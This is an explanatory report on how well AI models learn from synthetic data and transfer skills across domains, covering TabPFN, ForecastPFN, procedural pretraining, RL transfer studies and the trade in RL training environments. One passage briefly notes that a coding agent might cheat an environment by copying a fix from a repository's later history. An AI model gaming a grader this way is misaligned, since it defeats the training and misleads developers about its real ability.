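Most benchmarks choose test rows at random, so these rows closely resemble the ones with known answers. In practice, a hospital may want to predict outcomes for next year's patients from this year's data, or a company may want to use a model in a country it has no data from. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases, with 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates. The paper compared three networks, pretrained on many tables and used without tuning, with eight conventional methods.

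At least one of the pretrained networks matched or beat every conventional method on 70% of the datasets. The networks did worse on very large tables and on grouped tables, where the test rows come from a group, such as a hospital or country, that is missing from the known rows. Once the researchers accounted for size and grouping, no other property they examined made a significant difference. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so they had little incentive to find these weaknesses.

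Large tables are probably difficult because a conventional model can learn most of what it needs from hundreds of thousands of rows, which leaves little for earlier training to add. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved models from English to Python. The computing power needed to train on very large artificial tables may also be a factor.

Grouped tables break the method's assumption that the hidden rows follow the same rule as the visible ones. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted the prior to generate more realistic tables in which the test rows come from a new group. The model now matches the best conventional methods on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, though not on the full benchmark. This suggests that developers can fix a weakness by widening the prior, but two other changes may also have contributed. Prior Labs changed the network, and on some datasets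 it let TabPFN use a column identifying each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes.

Doctors would probably notice little difference between TabPFN-2.5 and conventional methods. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with 12 conventional methods on 12 medical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. The best conventional method beat TabPFN on ten tasks and lost on two, but most differences were within 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TabPFN typically took about five times as long.

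This comparison is somewhat unfair to TabPFN, because it uses whichever of the 12 other methods did best on each task. The largest table also had about 139,500 patients, well above the 100,000 rows TabPFN was designed for. Even so, a hospital with plenty of records and a good conventional model would have gained little accuracy by switching to TabPFN.

### Forecasting from invented time series

Dooley, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *ForecastPFN*, applied the method to time series, such as a shop's daily sales. Their program invents each series by multiplying three parts:

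value = trend × seasonal pattern × noise

In each artificial series, the trend can be linear or exponential, and the seasonal pattern combines weekly, monthly and yearly cycles. Training a network on 300,000 of these series took 30 hours on one graphics card.

ForecastPFN was then tested on seven real datasets, including electricity use, exchange rates, traffic and weather. It received only the last 36 values of a series, while most of the other methods could also train on earlier values. When those methods had 50 earlier values, ForecastPFN had the lowest average error on three of the seven datasets. On the other four, the best method was a simple rule that repeats either the latest value or the latest seasonal cycle. On the traffic data, repeating the seasonal cycle gave about a third of ForecastPFN's error.

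The other models overtook ForecastPFN when they had more target data to train on. On an illness dataset, a conventional neural network's error fell from 1.24 to 0.71 as its training data grew from 50 values to 500, while ForecastPFN's error stayed at 1.09. With 500 values, ForecastPFN was still best on two of the seven datasets. So even this early model was useful for forecasting sales of a new product with a few weeks of data, but less so for a product with a long sales history.

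A prior for tables can now also work for forecasting. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that its general model, with no further training on time series, beat an earlier version specialised for time series on a forecasting benchmark.

### What users and designers still supply

TabPFN can be trained without any data from the target task, but it still needs examples from that task as input. The hospital has to supply records of past patients, including whether each one returned. Until the hospital has such records, the network can't learn what predicts readmission there. TabPFN is the strongest evidence so far that a system can learn how to learn without real examples, but it doesn't show that a system can do a new job without them.

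*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) found that a network that has learned how to learn from examples can also apply that skill to new kinds of data. After training on real images, the network could classify text and sound from a few labelled examples. But separate pretrained networks first turned the text and sound into numbers, and the user again had to supply the examples.

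The designers supply knowledge of the target through the prior, much as engineers do when they choose the ranges for domain randomization. ForecastPFN could recognise weekly and yearly cycles because Dooley and colleagues had put cycles of 7 and 365.25 days into its training data. They warn that it may do badly on cycles of unusual length, such as 41 or 89 days. The designers of Amazon's first Mitra model drew half of its invented data from equations linking causes to effects and half from decision trees, according to *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026).

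Real tables can also influence a prior indirectly, because designers can learn from benchmark results without training a model on the benchmark's tables. The BeyondArena benchmark revealed weaknesses in June 2026, and in September Prior Labs released a model with a prior adjusted for several of them.

The method also requires a program that generates realistic tasks. Writing one is fairly easy for tables, because a few kinds of random function produce patterns like those in medicine, finance and engineering. Writing one for lawsuits would be much harder, because it would have to generate realistic cases, including how a judge would respond to each argument.

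### Abstract sequences as a warm-up for language models

Artificial data can also prepare a language model to learn from real text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on short sequences of meaningless symbols generated by simple programs. One task was to put the symbols in order, and another was to combine two lists and remove the duplicates. They then trained the models on ordinary text, code or mathematics. This built on Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that a model learned more per token (a word or part of a word) from sequences in artificial languages with strict grammars than from natural language.

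Jiang and colleagues measured how much ordinary data a model needed after the warm-up to predict new data as well as a model without one. The saving factors follow from their figures:

| Model | Ordinary data | Share still needed | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Web text | 55% | 1.8 |
| Small | Code | 67% | 1.5 |
| Small | Mathematics | 86% | 1.2 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Web text | 66% | 1.5 |
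| 1.3 billion parameters | Code | 75% | 1.3 |

For the small model trained on web text, a very short warm-up of about 2 million artificial tokens replaced nearly 300 million tokens of text, or about 140 for each artificial token. For the larger model, 82 million artificial tokens replaced 2.1 billion tokens of text, or about 26 each, so the saving per artificial token was smaller. Even the largest models in these experiments are tiny by current standards and were trained on little text for their size, so it's unclear how much text a leading developer would save.

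The models seem to learn from the structure of the sequences. In one test, a very small model had to find the value that belonged to a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. Its accuracy was 11% without a warm-up and 98% after training on sequences of correctly nested brackets. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within the training sequences, the benefit disappeared. The warm-up had a much smaller effect on ordinary tests, raising one commonsense reasoning score from 37.3% to 38.2% and another from 27.6% to 28.3%.

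*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found a larger benefit on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Small language models spent 1% of their training on a warm-up task about a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. This raised their scores on one set of these questions by up to 3.9 points, although they predicted ordinary text about as well as models without the warm-up. A task about a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, didn't produce the same gains.

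Mixing the stack task into ordinary text helped far less than training on it first, and adding it after pretraining gave no benefit. A developer therefore can't improve an existing language model this way and would have to train a new one from the start.

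## Language models trained on games, maths or code and tested on other subjects

Reasoning models learn to reason mostly from maths and code problems, and Toner's second question was whether the gains carry over to everything else. Since 2025 researchers have tested this directly by training a model on one subject and measuring how its scores change in others.

### How a language model learns from graded answers

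The most common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each score with the group's average. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, give the formula A = (R − mean) / standard deviation. R is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A is called the advantage.
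4. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the words in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the words in answers with a negative one less probable. A limit on each change keeps one batch of problems from altering the model too much.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will get at least one correct answer in 57% of its groups of eight, but a model that solves it one time in a thousand will do so in fewer than 1%, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from.

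Each answer gets a single score, which doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Over thousands of problems, however, habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common. Some of them, such as checking a calculation or trying a simple case first, could help in almost any subject. More mundane habits could help too, such as finishing within the length limit and putting the final answer where the grader looks for it. Both kinds raise scores in new subjects, but people usually mean only the first kind when they talk about better reasoning.

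The main alternative is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. The model trains to reproduce answers that a person or a stronger model wrote.

### Practising on games

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, built more than 360 games that language models can play through text. The model sees walls, objects and enemies as symbols on a grid and replies with a named action, such as moving right. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 100 of these games. Its average score on new rounds of the same games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

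They then tested it on problems from Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 programs that generate and grade problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and logic (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025). The model had three tries at each of 3,100 problems. It scored 63.48% after training on games, 62.29% after training on maths, 58.98% after training on code and 56.04% with no further training.

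Training on games did help with problems that aren't games, but a lead of 1.19 points over maths is too small to show that games are the better source. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained only one model on each subject, and another run could change the order. The maths model also practised on just 100 fixed problems, when developers normally use thousands, while each game produces a new round every time.

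The order also depended on how long the models' answers could be. The maths-trained model did best with limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens per answer. At 16,000 there was no clear difference between maths and games, and games led only at about 32,000. Even at that limit, the original model ran out of space on 22.55% of its answers, and the game-trained model on 6.54%. This drop of 16 points is about twice the gain in accuracy, so learning to finish could explain a large part of the improvement. The original model may often have repeated itself, since doubling its limit from 16,000 to 32,000 improved its accuracy by less than two points. Practice of any kind may have taught it to stop and answer, as training on maths and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers.

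Outside Reasoning Gym, the researchers found no clear benefit:

| Test | Before training on games | After | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, about 32,000 tokens | 56.04% | 63.48% | +6.55 to +8.34 |
| Maths contests | 78.55% | 78.42% | −2.46 to +2.19 |
| Software repair, SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −4.80 to 0.00 |
| Software repair, SWE-bench Pro | 7.99% | 8.85% | −1.56 to +3.30 |

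Training on games produced no measurable gain on the maths contests, where the models could write up to 65,500 tokens and the original model already did well. The intervals are wide enough that a gain of two or three points is possible, but not one as large as on Reasoning Gym.

An experiment by Stojanovski and colleagues also suggests that something other than skill at games carries over. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Reasoning Gym's games, and its algebra score rose from 24% to 46%. In a related test, similar training raised its score on a game it hadn't practised from 0% to only 3.3%. With so little skill at games, the model can't have been applying much of it to algebra. It had probably learned more general habits, including using the answer format, which earned a small separate reward during training.

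In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two visual games, a method they called ViGaL. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples, and in Rotation, the model has to tell whether an object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Training on Snake raised the model's average score across three groups of visual problems from 49.1% to 62.3%. Most of the gain came from arithmetic about scenes made of simple blocks, where the score rose from 54.9% to 82.6%. The score rose from 44.8% to 55.0% in geometry, and only from 47.7% to 49.4% in general visual maths.

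As a check, Xie and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching randomly chosen moves. The average stayed at 49.4%, so practice in the answer format can't explain the gain, which depended on learning to play well. Some of the improvement in maths may have come from the instructions, which advised the model, for example, to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without such advice, the visual maths score rose by only 0.3 points.

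The gains corresponded fairly closely to the skills each game uses. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while Rotation helped most with questions about angles and lengths. This looks like the transfer of particular spatial skills. Such transfer would help a model read engineering drawings, but it gives little reason to expect improvement in non-spatial tasks such as legal advice.

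ViGaL's lead over models trained on maths is also less impressive than it seems. After practising both games, the model scored 50.6% on visual maths, against 50.1% for a rival trained on maths problems. In geometry it led by 28.7 points, but mainly because the rival scored 3.8% on one set of questions, where the original model had scored 45.6%. A drop this large suggests that the rival gave its answers in the wrong form, in which case its score is a poor measure of how well it understood geometry.

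### Practising on maths and code

Maths and code matter more than games for forecasts because AI companies already train heavily on them. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks. On average, the trained models scored 2.87 percentage points higher in the domains they had trained on and 3.19 points lower in other domains.

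Individual models vary widely around these averages. One gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere, another gained about 25 in both, and eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domain. The medians, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, are a gain of about 1.7 points inside the trained domains and a loss of about 2.5 outside. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a few outliers, but it doesn't reliably predict what any one model will do.

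Among these 18 models, those trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on maths. Those trained only on maths gained 2.2 points on maths and 4.8 on code. Training on maths, code or both lowered scores on tests in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking by an average of 0.27 points.

The 18 developers had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on maths, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. Training on maths clearly improved code scores, more than training on code improved maths scores. Both lowered scores in the group covering law, finance and medicine. The maths-trained copy gained an average of 3.1 points in maths and lost an average of 1.8 everywhere else. But when the researchers repeated the maths training on a different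 model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, its scores outside maths rose by 1.4 points.

The copy trained on other subjects improved at maths but got worse at the professional tests that should have been closest to its training. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects have too little in common for practice in one, such as finance, to help with another, such as medicine. That is plausible, but some of the tests are poor measures of professional reasoning in models this small. One finance model scored 1.28% on a set of medical questions, while the model it started from scored 3.26%. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing would score far more than 3%. Differences between scores this low probably reflect how often the grader could find an answer at all.

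Li and colleagues found that training on maths can help a model in one neighbouring subject and harm it in another. After they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems, its average score rose from 9.07% to 24.08% on logic puzzles and fell from 67.46% to 60.60% on code. The code average combines two tests. The model's score rose from 70% to 82% on the first and fell from 65% to 39% on the second. It seems unlikely that the model became both much better and much worse at writing short programs. Only the second test put worked examples in the prompt, so the model may have lost some of its ability to follow examples.

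Training on code also had mixed effects. It improved most scores outside coding for a version of the model that already followed instructions well, but lowered most of them for the raw pretrained version, partly because that version carried over the rigid format of its coding answers. Scores dropped severely when Li and colleagues tested a model with a different template around each question from the one used in training.

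Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *When Domains Interact*. They trained copies of one pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, and tested every copy on all four. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
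| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model got much better at maths whatever it practised. Training on logic problems about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth improved its maths almost as much as training on maths problems did. But the model learned to solve logic problems reliably only when it trained on them, and the same was true of puzzles. A forecaster who looked only at the maths scores would have thought transfer was nearly complete.

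The order of training also mattered. The model scored 38.3% on science questions after training on science alone. Training on maths first raised the score to 40.8%, while training on maths afterwards lowered it to 25.4%. The model was small, so this may not hold for larger ones.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divide in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models got better at maths, code and science after practice in other subjects, but improved meaningfully at logic, questions about tables and predicting a program's output only after practising those same tasks. Choosing training problems of suitable difficulty raised scores in the trained subject but reduced transfer to others. A developer who tunes the training data to maximise maths scores may therefore get weaker results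 in other subjects.

### Practice compared with imitation

Part of the disagreement over maths comes from studies that treat all training on maths as the same. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on one set of maths problems in two ways. One copy practised by RL. The other imitated correct solutions by a stronger model. Their average scores, in per cent, were:

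| Tests | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RL score in the middle row, but its four scores average 51.0.) The two copies had similar scores in maths but very different ones on everyday tasks. The share of instructions the model followed correctly fell from 69% to 42% after imitation, but was 70% after RL.

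The RL gains are less broad than the middle row suggests. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The medical exam score rose by only 2.6 points, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that training on maths does little to improve performance in medicine.

To see why imitation did more damage, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training had changed the model's internal activity and its choice of words. RL changed both less. In maths answers it mainly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation altered many words with no bearing on the problem. This makes sense because in RL the model learns from answers it wrote itself, so it only has to make some of its existing behaviour more frequent. Imitation trains it to write like another model, which also affects conversations that have nothing to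 do with maths.

The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to who wrote the training text. Training on the model's own answers transferred well with both RL and supervised learning, while learning from text by someone else was harmful. RL therefore isn't essential, and a developer could get the same benefit by having a model write many answers and training it on the good ones.

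Games show the same contrast. When Xie and colleagues trained their model to imitate correct Snake moves, its visual maths score fell by 9.7 points and its geometry score by 12.7. SIMA 2, which learned mostly from recordings of human players, also got worse at maths, code and science.

RL works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, because it learns only from its successes. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined this with questions about cause and effect. Each question describes ten linked yes-or-no variables and gives all the relevant probabilities. The model must work out what observing one variable implies about another, what would happen if someone set a variable by hand, or what would have happened if things had gone differently. The researchers trained models on one type of question and tested them on the others.

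Models with 7 or 32 billion parameters did better on the new types of question when trained by RL than when trained to give the correct answer directly, but models with 3 billion did worse. Before training, the smallest model tried to work through the sums but rarely got them right, so its working seldom earned a reward. After training, it had mostly stopped showing its working and just gave an answer. RL had reinforced a shortcut for the training questions that was of little use on the new types.

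### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the scores before training explain many of the contradictions. Yang and colleagues used the same pretrained model as Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Where and What to Reward?*. Before training, it scored about 40% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, in the first study and 71.6% in the second. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, guessing would give 25%. The model scored about 10% in Yang and colleagues' study, while Yin and colleagues recorded 43.4% on a subset of the questions.

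A model that scores 10% on such a test must often be failing to give an answer that the grader can read. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on maths raised the score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, it left the score at 43.4%. The first result looks like transfer from maths to science, but the second suggests little or no transfer.

In another example, from Li and colleagues, a pretrained model solved 0.27% of one set of logic puzzles before training on code and 31.24% afterwards. But the version that already followed instructions solved 31.50% without training on code. The training seems to have taught the pretrained model to respond properly, which let it solve puzzles it was already capable of solving.

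The choice of starting model explains much of the pattern in the results. Studies that start from a raw pretrained model usually find large gains in many subjects, because the model is learning for the first time to reason at length and state its answer clearly. Hu and colleagues started their controlled runs from a model that had already learned this by imitating a much stronger one, and they found small gains and some losses. Current commercial models are far more like Hu and colleagues' starting model than like a raw pretrained one.

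A model's starting point doesn't fully explain gains in other subjects. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 14 million example answers before any RL, so the model had already learned how to respond. The paper reports that RL on maths then raised the model's GPQA score from 42.7% to 58.5%, a larger gain than RL on science produced. The model's code score rose by a few points, and its score on a test of using software tools barely changed, from 50.05% to 50.32%.

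A study will find good transfer from maths if it tests only science and code, but little if it tests tool use or legal questions. Many of the science questions in GPQA require calculation, so they need the same careful working as maths. Using tools means choosing a function, filling in its inputs and responding to the results over several turns, and maths problems give no practice in any of this.

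Conversation is a target on which the kind of reward matters too. Yin and colleagues trained copies of their model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the source of the prompts and the way of scoring. Some copies received a score from a checker, and others from a reward model, a network that predicts which of several responses people would prefer. Neither maths nor science questions with a checker made the model a very good conversationalist:

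| Trained on | Scored by | MATH500 | Short programs (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation, without anyone checking the answers, improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths did. Skills from maths carried over to conversation only partly, and more data of the same kind didn't help. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3% on conversation, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. This weakens the case that training on maths and code will be enough, because much paid work calls for responses that have no single right answer.

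The reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences, so it brings in target data indirectly. The last row therefore doesn't show a model learning to converse without target data.

### New skill or better use of old knowledge

Yin and colleagues' results also make it less clear what carries over. Training on maths, chat or general science questions produces nearly the same improvement in maths and code, so the improvement probably has little to do with the content of the training data. Most of the gain on checkable subjects also comes within the first 1,000 training prompts. Both findings fit the view that RL brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models improved at maths even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, and it's hard to see how a model could learn new maths from such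 rewards.

In this case, the training is better described as bringing out existing ability than as fixing the format of answers. Yin and colleagues sorted the mistakes on MATH500 by cause. Answers with correct reasoning in the wrong form were rare even before training, at 1.8%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%. The trained models therefore reasoned better, though possibly by more consistently using methods they had already learned.

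Researchers try to tell whether training has added new skills by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If the original model can solve as many problems as the trained one when given enough attempts, training has only made existing successes more frequent. Yin and colleagues found that three of their trained models solved more contest maths problems than the original models at every number of attempts up to 32. Cheng and colleagues found that training enabled their models to solve new problems in a type of logic puzzle that rarely appears in pretraining text, but results on other tasks varied.

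A limited number of attempts can't show whether training gave a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average. It has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so the problem will usually seem too hard for it. If training raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to about 97%. The model then appears to have gained a new ability, though it could occasionally solve the problem before training.

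Cheng and colleagues propose that the effect of practice depends on the subject. Pretraining text contains a lot of maths, code and science, so almost any practice helps a model use what it already knows. It contains few logic grids or tables with questions attached, so the model has to learn those skills by practising them. In Yang and colleagues' table, scores on logic and puzzles rose substantially only after practice on the task itself, which fits this explanation. But neither group measured what the pretraining text contained, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

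In the Reasoning Gym experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues gave the same kind of maths practice to two models with 3 billion parameters. On a benchmark of competition-style problems, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Meta's Llama 3.2 rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. The two started at a similar level, so something in their earlier training must have made Qwen respond far more to the practice.

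A model has already read a lot of law, and on this account, practice in maths could in principle help it apply that reading more carefully, even without much task-specific data. Evidence from Hu and colleagues suggests that this rarely happens in small models. Better use of old knowledge also can't supply facts that no text contains, such as how a particular client prefers to settle disputes.

None of these studies measured a saving factor. They compared scores after a fixed amount of training, which doesn't show how many legal or medical examples a thousand maths problems would replace.

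### From small models to frontier models

Most of the controlled studies used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because training many copies of a larger model costs too much. Most of those models also came from one family, Qwen, and Stojanovski and colleagues found that another family can respond quite differently.

It is also unclear whether larger models transfer skills better or worse. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were better at applying their skill to new types of question. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the trained domain grew with model size. These findings can all be true because the three studies used different tasks, but they don't show a consistent trend that forecasters could extend.

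Small models are good evidence about how transfer works, because the damage from imitation, the dependence on early successes and the misleading effect of answer formats all follow from training methods that larger models share. They are weaker evidence about the size of the gains. A frontier model already answers in the right form and reasons at length, so it has little room for the easy improvements that make up most of the gains in several of these studies. But it also knows far more law and medicine, so practice may bring out more.

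Frontier developers also train on many subjects at once. In *To Mix or To Merge*, practice in maths, code and science did not improve tool use on its own, but it seemed to help when combined with practice on tools. A model trained only on tools scored 59.1%, and two models that combined all the subjects scored 60.7% and 61.4%. If this holds more widely, a model may need a small amount of practice on the target task before it can apply what it learned elsewhere.

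Two reports on models with hundreds of billions of parameters give conflicting evidence on whether skills carry over. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained a coding agent by RL on many tasks based on real software problems. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that this also improved the model on other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. Xiaomi takes this as a sign that agent training builds broadly useful problem-solving skills.

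*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on code and search alone did not improve DeepSeek's model on three benchmarks of tool use. Code and search involve many steps and real feedback, so they should have been a closer match to tool use than maths is. DeepSeek still had to generate artificial agent tasks that resembled the target tasks, and RL on these alone improved the model's results substantially.

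## Computer use and the training environments that laboratories buy

Other leading developers, like DeepSeek, train their models on tasks that closely resemble the work they will do. They buy practice copies of spreadsheets, browsers and office programs. This spending is indirect evidence that training on maths and code is not enough, because the companies can test privately how far skills carry over and would have little reason to buy a practice version of Excel if those skills carried over well.

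### Copies, tasks and graders

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI companies for Epoch AI. A typical environment for office work consists of a copy of a program, a set of tasks and a grader that scores the results. In a copy of Airbnb, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. In a copy of Excel, it might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct one. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

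Some work has no single correct result. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from November 2026, gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint and may hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each slide deck.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the most important quality of an environment is that a model can't cheat in it. For example, a coding agent might find the fix in a repository's later history and copy it. Several buyers also want the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts at a task, since it learns nothing from a task it always fails. One person suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task therefore becomes less useful as models improve.

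Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 start-ups that sell training environments. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) Most had fewer than 20 employees and worked for one to three customers. Some hired overseas developers to build copies of sites such as DoorDash. Larger data contractors, including Surge and Mercor, also sell environments, and AI companies build some of their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

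Coding tasks are easier to produce in bulk because software archives already contain both problems and answers. The public project SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 proposed changes to shared code. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand and the change fixed every such failure without breaking other tests. Fewer than 5% of the changes passed this and other filters, but that left about 21,000 tasks that nobody had to write by hand. Expense reports and sales presentations don't come with tests, so vendors have to pay people to write the tasks.

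### What the environments cost

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| Computation to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Exclusive use of an environment | 4 to 5 times the normal price |

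The price of a website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel. The other figures come from Barber and Denain, who took the computation figure from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. At these prices, the tasks usually cost more than the copy. For example, a $20,000 copy with 200 tasks at $1,000 each costs $220,000, and training on all the tasks takes another $480,000 of computation.

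OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. At the usual price, 500 copies would cost about $10 million, but total spending is much larger. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to 许 (Xu), in the Chinese news report *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, by July 2026 SemiAnalysis said good software tasks were selling for more than $10,000 each and expected the laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion for the year. Those budgets may cover more than environments.

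Computing still costs more than training environments. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the company spent $1 billion on environments evenly over a year, the $500 million spent in each half would be at most about a twelfth of that computing bill.

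The trade in training environments has grown quickly. An executive at the data company Scale AI said in February that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

### Patel's argument from the laboratories' spending

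In December 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that this spending tells against short forecasts. His essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, concerns AGI, which he defines as AI that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The argument has four steps:

1. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, it is pointless to train them on each program in advance. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might ever need.
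2. The laboratories pay for such training, in web browsers, Excel and much else.
3. The laboratories therefore don't expect models to learn on the job soon.
4. Most jobs require this kind of learning, so AGI isn't imminent.

For the fourth step, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been checking slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run, as would the next small task. Human workers are valuable because they can learn such things from a few comments.

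The first step is the weakest, because a laboratory that fully expected models to learn on the job would still buy the website environment described above. Suppose models could already learn on the job, and learning a program took $1 of computation per customer. Learning it for ten million customers would cost $10 million, while the environment costs $700,000 including computation. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. He may well be right, but then the purchase of a copy of Excel is little evidence about whether models can learn those skills.

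Custom training is better evidence for his view. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that use RL to train models for individual companies, on tasks such as opening and closing tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. If a model could learn a company's procedures in its first week there, few customers would pay for custom training. Its use suggests that models were still poor at learning on the job in January 2026, but doesn't show how long that would last.

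The purchases are also weak evidence about when models will learn on the job. Zvi replies to Patel that training on more data works now and learning on the fly doesn't, and asks what would happen to the learning when a new model arrives every two months. A laboratory could buy an environment this year and still expect models to learn on the job in two years, because the environment only has to pay for itself before something better replaces it.

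Automating jobs one at a time might also be enough. According to Zvi's summary, Amodei says that without wider generalisation, models could still learn to do everything that developers can check, including software engineering. Zvi adds that many seemingly uncheckable tasks break down into parts a program can check.

Laboratories could afford to train models one job at a time. If each occupation took 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, a thousand occupations would cost $10 billion, plus $24 billion for computation. Patel estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. But he doubts that any fixed set of skills could automate even one job, because the work differs between people and from day to day. Buying more tasks can solve that problem only if practice on them also prepares a model for tasks that nobody thought to include.

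### The bet on breadth

The laboratories may care less about Excel itself than about what a model learns from practising in thousands of different environments. In Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2026 essay, Patel describes their bet that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will learn general habits, such as how to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. On this view, practising spreadsheet tasks would help a model even if it never used a spreadsheet after training.

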